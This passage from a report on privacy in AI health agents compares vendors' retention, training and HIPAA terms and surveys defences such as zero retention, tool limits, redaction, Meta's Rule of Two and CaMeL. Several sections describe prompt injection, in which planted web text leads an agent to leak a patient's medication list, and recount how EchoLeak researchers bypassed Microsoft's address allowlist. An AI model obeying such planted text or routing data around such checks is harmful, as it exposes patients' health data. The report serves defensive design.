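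Since July, users have had to arrange most of that separation themselves. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, conversations that use linked records can create memories for later chats if memory is on. Chats from the earlier product stay in a project that keeps the old separation. Users can get a similar result by creating a new project with project-only memory, but probably few will. The GDPR's rule on default settings would make this change hard to defend in Europe, where OpenAI does not offer the product.

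Microsoft still separates Copilot Health from the rest of Copilot. When someone first uses Copilot Health, Microsoft makes a one-time offer to review their earlier Copilot conversations about health and lets them choose what to add to their Health Profile. The original chats stay in Copilot, so anything the user adds is stored in both places. For ordinary Copilot, Microsoft advises people not to share sensitive details such as their health status if they would not want the company to use them.

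A health space limits where the product reuses a fact, but the same fact can remain in safety logs, backups and the systems of the company that fetched the records. A health space also does little against prompt injection, because if the patient asks about a drug interaction there and the agent opens a web page planted by an attacker, the page's text enters the same prompt as the medication list.

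### Deletion periods and exclusion from training

Most consumer companies delete a chat from the user's screen at once and from their storage later. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives 30 days for deletion from storage, with several exceptions. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years. It also keeps data connected with feedback for five years. A patient who presses the thumbs-down button because Claude missed a drug interaction could therefore cause Anthropic to keep that message much longer than 30 days.

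Turning off the training setting stops Anthropic from using chats in future training, but does not remove them from training already in progress or from finished models. The company also relies on de-identification, which calls for some caution because conversations can identify people without naming them, as the ferry skipper's message did.

A promise not to train on "health data" may cover less than a patient expects. In January, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on health chats, files or memories. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, limits that promise to data a user syncs from linked accounts. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may train on conversations that refer to the synced data and on content derived from it. If ChatGPT quotes a diagnosis from a synced hospital record, OpenAI may be able to train on the answer but not on the record.

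The privacy association IAPP noted that all five consumer health products launched between January and March 2026 came with a promise not to train on health data. OpenAI's current terms are weaker. Anthropic's launch promise covered health data that Claude reads through linked accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic would also keep this data out of Claude's memory. Health information that a patient types without linking an account presumably falls under the ordinary training setting.

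Amazon appears to train Health AI on some material derived from real cases. Fierce Healthcare quotes the company comparing this training to the way clinicians "learn from real cases while protecting patient privacy". Amazon also says it does not use PHI from One Medical or Amazon Pharmacy to market general merchandise.

State law could eventually matter more than these promises. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some new laws limit processing to what is necessary for the service a person requested. If courts read "necessary" narrowly, and the law has no exception for product improvement, a company might be unable to train on health conversations even if its terms allow it.

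### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the model provider processes a prompt and returns the answer without writing either to lasting storage. The hospital's software keeps the conversation and sends the relevant parts again with the next message. This removes the provider's copy, but not the copies held by the hospital and its other vendors. It helps with storage limitation under the GDPR and leaves less for the provider to return or destroy when the contract ends.

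HIPAA does not require zero retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers the service developers use to build on Claude, says organisations with PHI should use its "HIPAA readiness" arrangement and do not also need zero retention. This arrangement combines a business associate agreement with encryption, access controls and audit logs. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* named its Zero Retention API as the eligible developer service, but OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* now lets covered customers send PHI to listed services even if OpenAI retains it.

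Both arrangements depend on which features the agent uses. The table gives Anthropic's terms for features that a health agent might need.

| Feature | Zero retention available? | HIPAA readiness available? | What Anthropic may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | Yes | Yes | Nothing after the reply under zero retention |
| Memory tool | Yes | Yes | Nothing extra, because the customer stores the memories |
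| Web search | Yes, without dynamic filtering | Yes, without dynamic filtering | Nothing after the reply under zero retention |
| Fetching a web page | Yes, without dynamic filtering | No | Nothing after the reply, though the website may log the request |
| Running code | No | No | Data for up to 30 days |
| Connector to outside tool servers | No | No | Data under the standard policy |
| Agents that Anthropic hosts | No, unless the customer hosts them | No | Transcripts until the customer deletes them |

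The terms are stricter for a model that only answers than for a hosted agent that remembers and acts. OpenAI's developer service has a similar gap. OpenAI does not list its hosted agents among the services that can handle PHI, and it keeps their stored state until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has zero retention for other requests. A hospital can still build an agent under the stricter terms, but it has to run the memory and most of the tools itself.

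A developer can also accidentally use a feature that zero retention doesn't cover. Anthropic's software usually returns an error if a customer with HIPAA readiness requests an ineligible feature, but if a customer with zero retention requests one, the software accepts the request and applies that feature's normal retention period. An engineer who adds code execution to a portal agent might therefore create a copy of patients' data that is kept for 30 days without noticing.

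### The dispute over retention for newer models

Zero retention became harder to get in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30-day retention for its most capable models on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company argued that it can detect some kinds of misuse only by comparing many requests over time, such as an attacker spreading a task across several accounts.

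Amazon at first required customers who used these models through its Bedrock service to let it share their prompts with Anthropic, which was a problem for hospitals. InfoQ (2026) quoted a customer with health data who had a business associate agreement with Amazon's cloud company but not with Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock blocked the new models unless an account had explicitly allowed the sharing, which gave the customer some protection.

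Anthropic changed its retention policy less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The default is still 30 days, so the headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a new system that lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of misuse and sends any alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the text.

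Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use zero retention with the newer models for their "own internal business applications", according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. An assistant for hospital staff seems to fit that description better than a portal agent for patients does. A hospital should confirm that its use qualifies before relying on zero retention.

OpenAI announced a similar design in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Customers with zero retention keep the content on infrastructure they control. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content but the customer would hold the keys.

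These designs reduce the number of people who can read a patient's message, but they keep a stored copy, which full zero retention would not. They also do not remove the need for a business associate agreement. HHS said in its 2016 cloud computing guidance that a company storing encrypted PHI is a business associate even if it has no decryption key.

### Processing on the device or in a sealed cloud

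A model that runs on the patient's phone can answer a question without sending the prompt to anyone. However, the phone and its backups still hold the conversation, and models small enough to fit on a phone are usually less capable than those in a data centre. The privacy benefit ends when the agent uses an outside tool, such as when it books an appointment and has to tell the clinic who is coming.

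A hospital can do something similar by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers. It then needs no agreement with a model provider, but its own staff have to secure and update the system. Local processing does not stop prompt injection. If a local agent has access to email and reads a page containing planted instructions, it can leak a medication list as easily as a hosted agent can.

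Sealed cloud processing is meant to give a large model some of the privacy of a local one. Apple introduced one version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The phone encrypts the request so that only certain servers can read it. Those servers delete the data after replying, and Apple designed them so that its own administrators cannot read the data. Apple publishes the servers' software, and before sending anything, the phone checks for cryptographic proof that the server is running a published version. Google announced a comparable system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

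This is stronger than a promise in a privacy policy because outside researchers can examine the published software. Users still have to trust the hardware and the company that made it. By contrast, Epstein Becker Green describes the privacy measures in ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as voluntary and contractual.

### Vendors' terms compared

The table gives the main terms as of early December 2026, except in the Google row, which reflects the Gemini apps privacy page as of 2025. The Anthropic API row draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the entry on Amazon's HIPAA status comes from Amazon's privacy notice for patients.

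| Product | Storage and deletion | Training | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Health in ChatGPT | Chats stay until the user deletes them; synced data goes within 30 days of disconnection | Not on synced data; on conversations if the user's setting allows | No business associate agreement |
| Anthropic, consumer Claude | Deleted chats leave storage within 30 days, with exceptions | Only if the user's setting allows; not on linked health data | No business associate agreement |
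| Microsoft, Copilot Health | 18 months by default for chats | No | Does not automatically apply |
| Google, Gemini apps (2025) | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that staff have reviewed | Yes, depending on settings | No business associate agreement |
| Amazon, Health AI | Amazon does not automatically add chats to the medical record | Apparently on material derived from cases | One Medical and Amazon Pharmacy are a single covered entity |
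| OpenAI, ChatGPT for Healthcare | Depends on the hospital's settings | No | Agreement available, but some features fall outside it |
| OpenAI, API | Safety logs for up to 30 days by default; zero retention with approval | Only if the customer opts in | Agreement available for listed services |
| Anthropic, API | 30 days by default; zero retention for some customers and models | Only with the customer's permission | Agreement available for listed features |

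Two patients using the same product under consumer terms can have quite different protection, because it depends heavily on their settings. Under business terms, protection depends more on how the customer configures the service. For example, Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that one API organisation cannot combine HIPAA readiness with zero retention. A customer that wants both for different purposes needs separate organisations and must make sure its staff send PHI to the right one.

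Healthcare products from the same vendor can also have different conditions. OpenAI tells individual clinicians not to enter PHI in ChatGPT for Clinicians until an agreement is in place, even though it does not train on what they enter. A doctor who saw only the promise about training could easily miss the need for an agreement.

### Limiting tools, destinations and automatic sending

An operator can limit an agent to the tools its current task needs. The software around the model should set this limit, because planted text can make a model ignore a written instruction but cannot give it a tool it does not have. Anthropic's *HealthEx*, the page for a connector that links Claude to medical records, lists nine tools, including separate ones for medications, laboratory results and allergies, and a general one for health records. For the drug-interaction check, an agent probably needs only the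 first three.

All nine tools fetch or search data, so the connector gives the agent no obvious way to alter a record. The agent can still pass on what it reads through another tool, such as email. Anthropic also warns that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that the tools won't change, so an operator has to review a connector again after approving it. A check before each look-up, such as the one Lee and colleagues tested, allows finer control, but someone must first decide what each task needs.

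Other designs restrict where the agent can send data. OpenAI's healthcare workspaces search OpenAI's own index of the web and do not pass queries to outside search companies. The business associate agreement does not cover browsing or network access for agents working in OpenAI's cloud, and those features are off by default. On the API, the agreement does not cover live web search, but it can cover search limited to stored pages if the customer has zero retention.

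If the hospital's agent in version A could read only stored pages and contact only the hospital's booking system, an attacker's planted text could still mislead it, since a stored page might include that text. But the agent would have no direct way to send the medication list to the attacker. These limits might also make the agent miss a recent safety warning or prevent it from using another clinic's booking page.

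A list of approved addresses can fail if one of them relays data elsewhere. The researchers who found EchoLeak got around Microsoft's restrictions by routing data through a Microsoft address that the browser already trusted. Such a list also doesn't limit what the agent sends to approved addresses, so the agent could send "depression, HIV positive" to a booking system that needs only a name and a time.

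A contract can cover a feature without a technical restriction on what an agent sends through it. OpenAI's agreement covers a feature for publishing websites to the public internet, but that does not make it safe to publish a patient's record. Outside plugins have their own rules, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* tells users to read each provider's privacy policy to find out how it handles their data.

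Operators can also require approval before the agent sends anything. ChatGPT users can choose among four permission levels for health data, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". ChatGPT asked first by default in July, but the default is now "Allow low-risk actions". This is looser than "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT can presumably read linked records without asking. Further safeguards apply before ChatGPT uses another plugin in a way that could disclose health information. They check whether the sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm.

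OpenAI says it tests these safeguards by having people attack them, but the help page gives no success rate. Approval works best when the screen shows the exact text and recipient, and when the agent asks rarely enough that people still read each request. A patient who has approved twenty harmless requests may not look closely at the next one. Patients would probably catch more of the serious mistakes if the agent asked before sending messages but not before every look-up.

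### Redacting data before or after the model reads it

Software can replace names, dates and record numbers with codes before it sends a prompt to the model. The hospital keeps the list that matches codes to patients and puts the names back into the answer. This limits what the model provider receives and what an attacker can steal with planted text. Free text is as hard to redact here as it is to de-identify for training. The software may also remove a detail the model needs, such as the date a patient started a drug.

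In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) tested redaction at the other end of the process, on the output of a system that estimates why an insurer might refuse to pay a hospital's claim. A coordinating agent calls four specialist agents, searches insurance policies and drafts a report. Fixed rules then remove patterns such as Social Security numbers, telephone numbers and full dates, and replace insurers' names and claim numbers with codes. Finally, a language model reviews the report against guidance on HIPAA and a GDPR checklist.

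The researchers ran the system on 100 synthetic claims and compared each draft with the released report. The drafts contained 280 identifiers, and automatic scanners found none in the released versions. The analysis did not change, so redaction did not make the reports less useful in this test. The reviewing model rated 98 of the 100 reports fully compliant.

The figure of 280 consists of 138 insurers' names, 141 claim numbers and a single pattern that could be PHI, so the test shows little about how well the system would remove a patient's details from a doctor's notes. The scanners also looked for known patterns, much as the redaction rules did, so both could miss an unexpected kind of identifier. Finding no leaks in only 100 reports is also statistically consistent with a leak rate of up to about 3 per cent.

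One sample report still listed a billed amount of $8,909 alongside a knee prosthesis, a biologic drug and migraine. If the report were real, someone with access to the claims database could probably match those details to a patient. Sharing such a report with the hospital's billing staff may be acceptable, since they are allowed to see the claim anyway, but publishing it would not be safe.

Redacting the finished report also does not protect earlier copies. The claim numbers and insurers' names had already gone to the model, gpt-oss-120b, which ran on a cloud service provided by another company, Groq. This was one of the models that opened unneeded identifiers in the tests by Lee and colleagues. If planted text made one of the specialist agents send data out, the leak would happen before redaction. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that their compliance agent does not establish legal compliance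 and that a cloud deployment would need suitable contracts.

Filtering the messages between agents, as in *AgentLeak*, catches leaks earlier, at the cost of some completed tasks.

### Separating untrusted text from private data

The most direct defence against prompt injection is to keep strangers' text away from the model that controls private data and outgoing messages. In October 2025, Meta proposed a simple version called the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted text, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating externally. The agent in the running example has all three, because it reads web pages, opens the medication list and books appointments.

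An operator could split that work into two sessions. The first would look up the drug interaction on the web using only the names of the drugs. The second would open the patient's record and book the appointment without reading any web pages. The first session should pass on only a limited result, such as "no interaction", "possible interaction" or "unknown", because its full notes could include the planted text.

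*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, describes a more flexible design called CaMeL. One model receives the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model extracts the values the program needs from documents and web pages, but it cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, the software checks whether the rules allow data from those sources to go to the recipient.

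In the running example, the planted page could corrupt the answer about the interaction, but it could not add a step to the program to email the medication list. A rule could also forbid sending the list to anyone except the patient and the clinic. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack, with guaranteed protection against the attacks its rules covered. The same kind of system without the defence completed 84 per cent.

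A loss of seven percentage points on AgentDojo seems reasonable for an agent that can read HIV records. But AgentDojo does not test clinical work, where more tasks may depend on instructions in documents. Under a strict design, if a discharge letter asked for a blood test, the agent would have to ignore the request or check with the patient first. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that lets the agent send whole charts to any clinic would protect very little.

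### What regulators have asked for

The table separates rules that organisations must follow from advice on how to do so.

| Authority | Binding rules | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Board | The GDPR's rules on minimisation, storage, default settings and security | Guidelines on data protection by design recommend automatic deletion, limits on temporary copies, and set periods for backups and logs |
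| France's CNIL | The GDPR | 2024 advice on generative AI favours secure local systems for sensitive data; a 2021 recommendation suggests keeping access logs for six months to a year in most cases |
| Spain's AEPD | The GDPR | February 2026 guidance on agents treats them as a way of processing data and asks organisations to include them in breach procedures |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | The UK GDPR | A January 2026 report on agents gives early views and warns about broad purposes and excessive access to data |
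| NHS England | Clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, alongside the UK GDPR | April 2025 guidance on note-taking tools covers procurement, safety, data protection and checks by clinicians |
| HHS | HIPAA's Privacy and Security Rules | Guidance on the minimum necessary standard and cloud computing |

The binding rules set a result, such as security appropriate to the risk, and leave the organisation to choose how to reach it. None of them requires zero data retention, a separate health space or a design like CaMeL. This gives vendors room to try new designs, but makes it hard for a small clinic to know when it has done enough.

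Nonbinding advice can still influence a case. A regulator investigating a leak might ask why a company ignored a published warning about giving agents excessive access. The company could answer that it used a different safeguard that worked just as well. It could not use that defense for breaking a binding rule, such as the Security Rule's requirement to record activity in systems that hold PHI.

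NHS England's standard DCB0129 requires the maker of a health IT system to assess clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the organisation using it to do the same. A tool that deletes its recording before a doctor has checked the note could be good for privacy but bad for safety. The standards do not resolve that conflict, but they require the maker and the organisation to consider it.

### What can defeat a deletion promise

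A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025, in the copyright case *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order covered chats users had deleted, whatever the topic, so a deleted conversation about HIV medication could have stayed on OpenAI's servers for months.

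OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The company still had to keep what it had already preserved. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million de-identified conversations, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The lawyers had to keep the material confidential.

The preservation order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve. This is probably the best practical argument for zero retention, since a court can still order a company to keep data during the 30 days before a promised deletion.

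Companies also make exceptions to their deletion promises for safety reviews. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention or HIPAA readiness. In its ordinary consumer and commercial products, it keeps the scores from its safety filters for up to seven years. OpenAI can give a customer written notice and withdraw zero retention if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. It also keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Filters make mistakes, so a medical photograph or a frank message about self-harm could end up in a long-term log.

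Subcontractors and connected services may keep copies after the main company has deleted its own. In the early version of ChatGPT Health, disconnecting a hospital record also deleted it from b.well, the intermediary. OpenAI cannot promise this for every outside tool, because under its developer terms, data sent to another company's tool server falls under that company's retention policy. If a patient's agent has put "HIV positive" in a clinic's booking form, deleting the chat does not remove that information from the booking.

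Companies also change their terms, as OpenAI did with its training promise. In its first instructions for Bedrock, Amazon said it would share prompts for Anthropic's newest models with Anthropic. Anthropic now says retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment, a change that favours customers. InfoQ reported that the original sharing option went live at the same time as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. A hospital can reduce this risk by requiring notice in its contract, but a patient using a consumer agent usually has to spot the change and delete their data in time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that each company outside HIPAA sets its own rules for storing and sharing health data.

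### Deletion and the need for logs

Deleting conversations quickly can make a leak impossible to investigate. A hospital whose logs go back only 30 days may have to notify every patient an older attack could have affected.

A complete log of patients' conversations is an obvious target for attackers and lawyers, so it is better to decide who should hold each kind of record than to keep everything. A hospital needs to know what its agent sent, but the model provider does not need its own copy for that purpose. If the hospital's software runs the tools, it can log each outgoing message itself while the provider keeps nothing.

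This becomes harder when the provider runs the whole agent. ShadowLeak left no trace on customers' own networks, so if the provider had also retained nothing, nobody would have had a record of what was sent out. A hospital that uses a hosted agent should therefore insist on receiving the agent's activity logs, including the text of outgoing requests, before it asks the provider to delete them.

The log can record disclosures without repeating the conversation. HIPAA gives patients a right to a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years, including impermissible ones. Each entry needs the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and the purpose. "Medication list sent to an unknown address" would meet most of these requirements without naming any drugs. A hospital could keep such entries for six years and the full text of outgoing messages for a much shorter time,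 perhaps a year, encrypted with a key that few people can use.

Keeping access logs for a year would be at the upper end of the CNIL's usual range, and long enough to investigate a flaw that took several months to find. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months once those rules apply. Even short log entries can reveal health information. For example, a record that an agent opened a file from an HIV clinic implies a diagnosis, so logs need the same access controls as the patient's chart.

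When a consumer company runs the agent, no hospital holds the logs, so the company that made the mistake also controls the evidence of it. The company could give users their own record of what the agent sent and to whom, and let them choose how long to keep it. The patient in version B could then see that the agent had sent their medication list to a stranger, even if the company never noticed.
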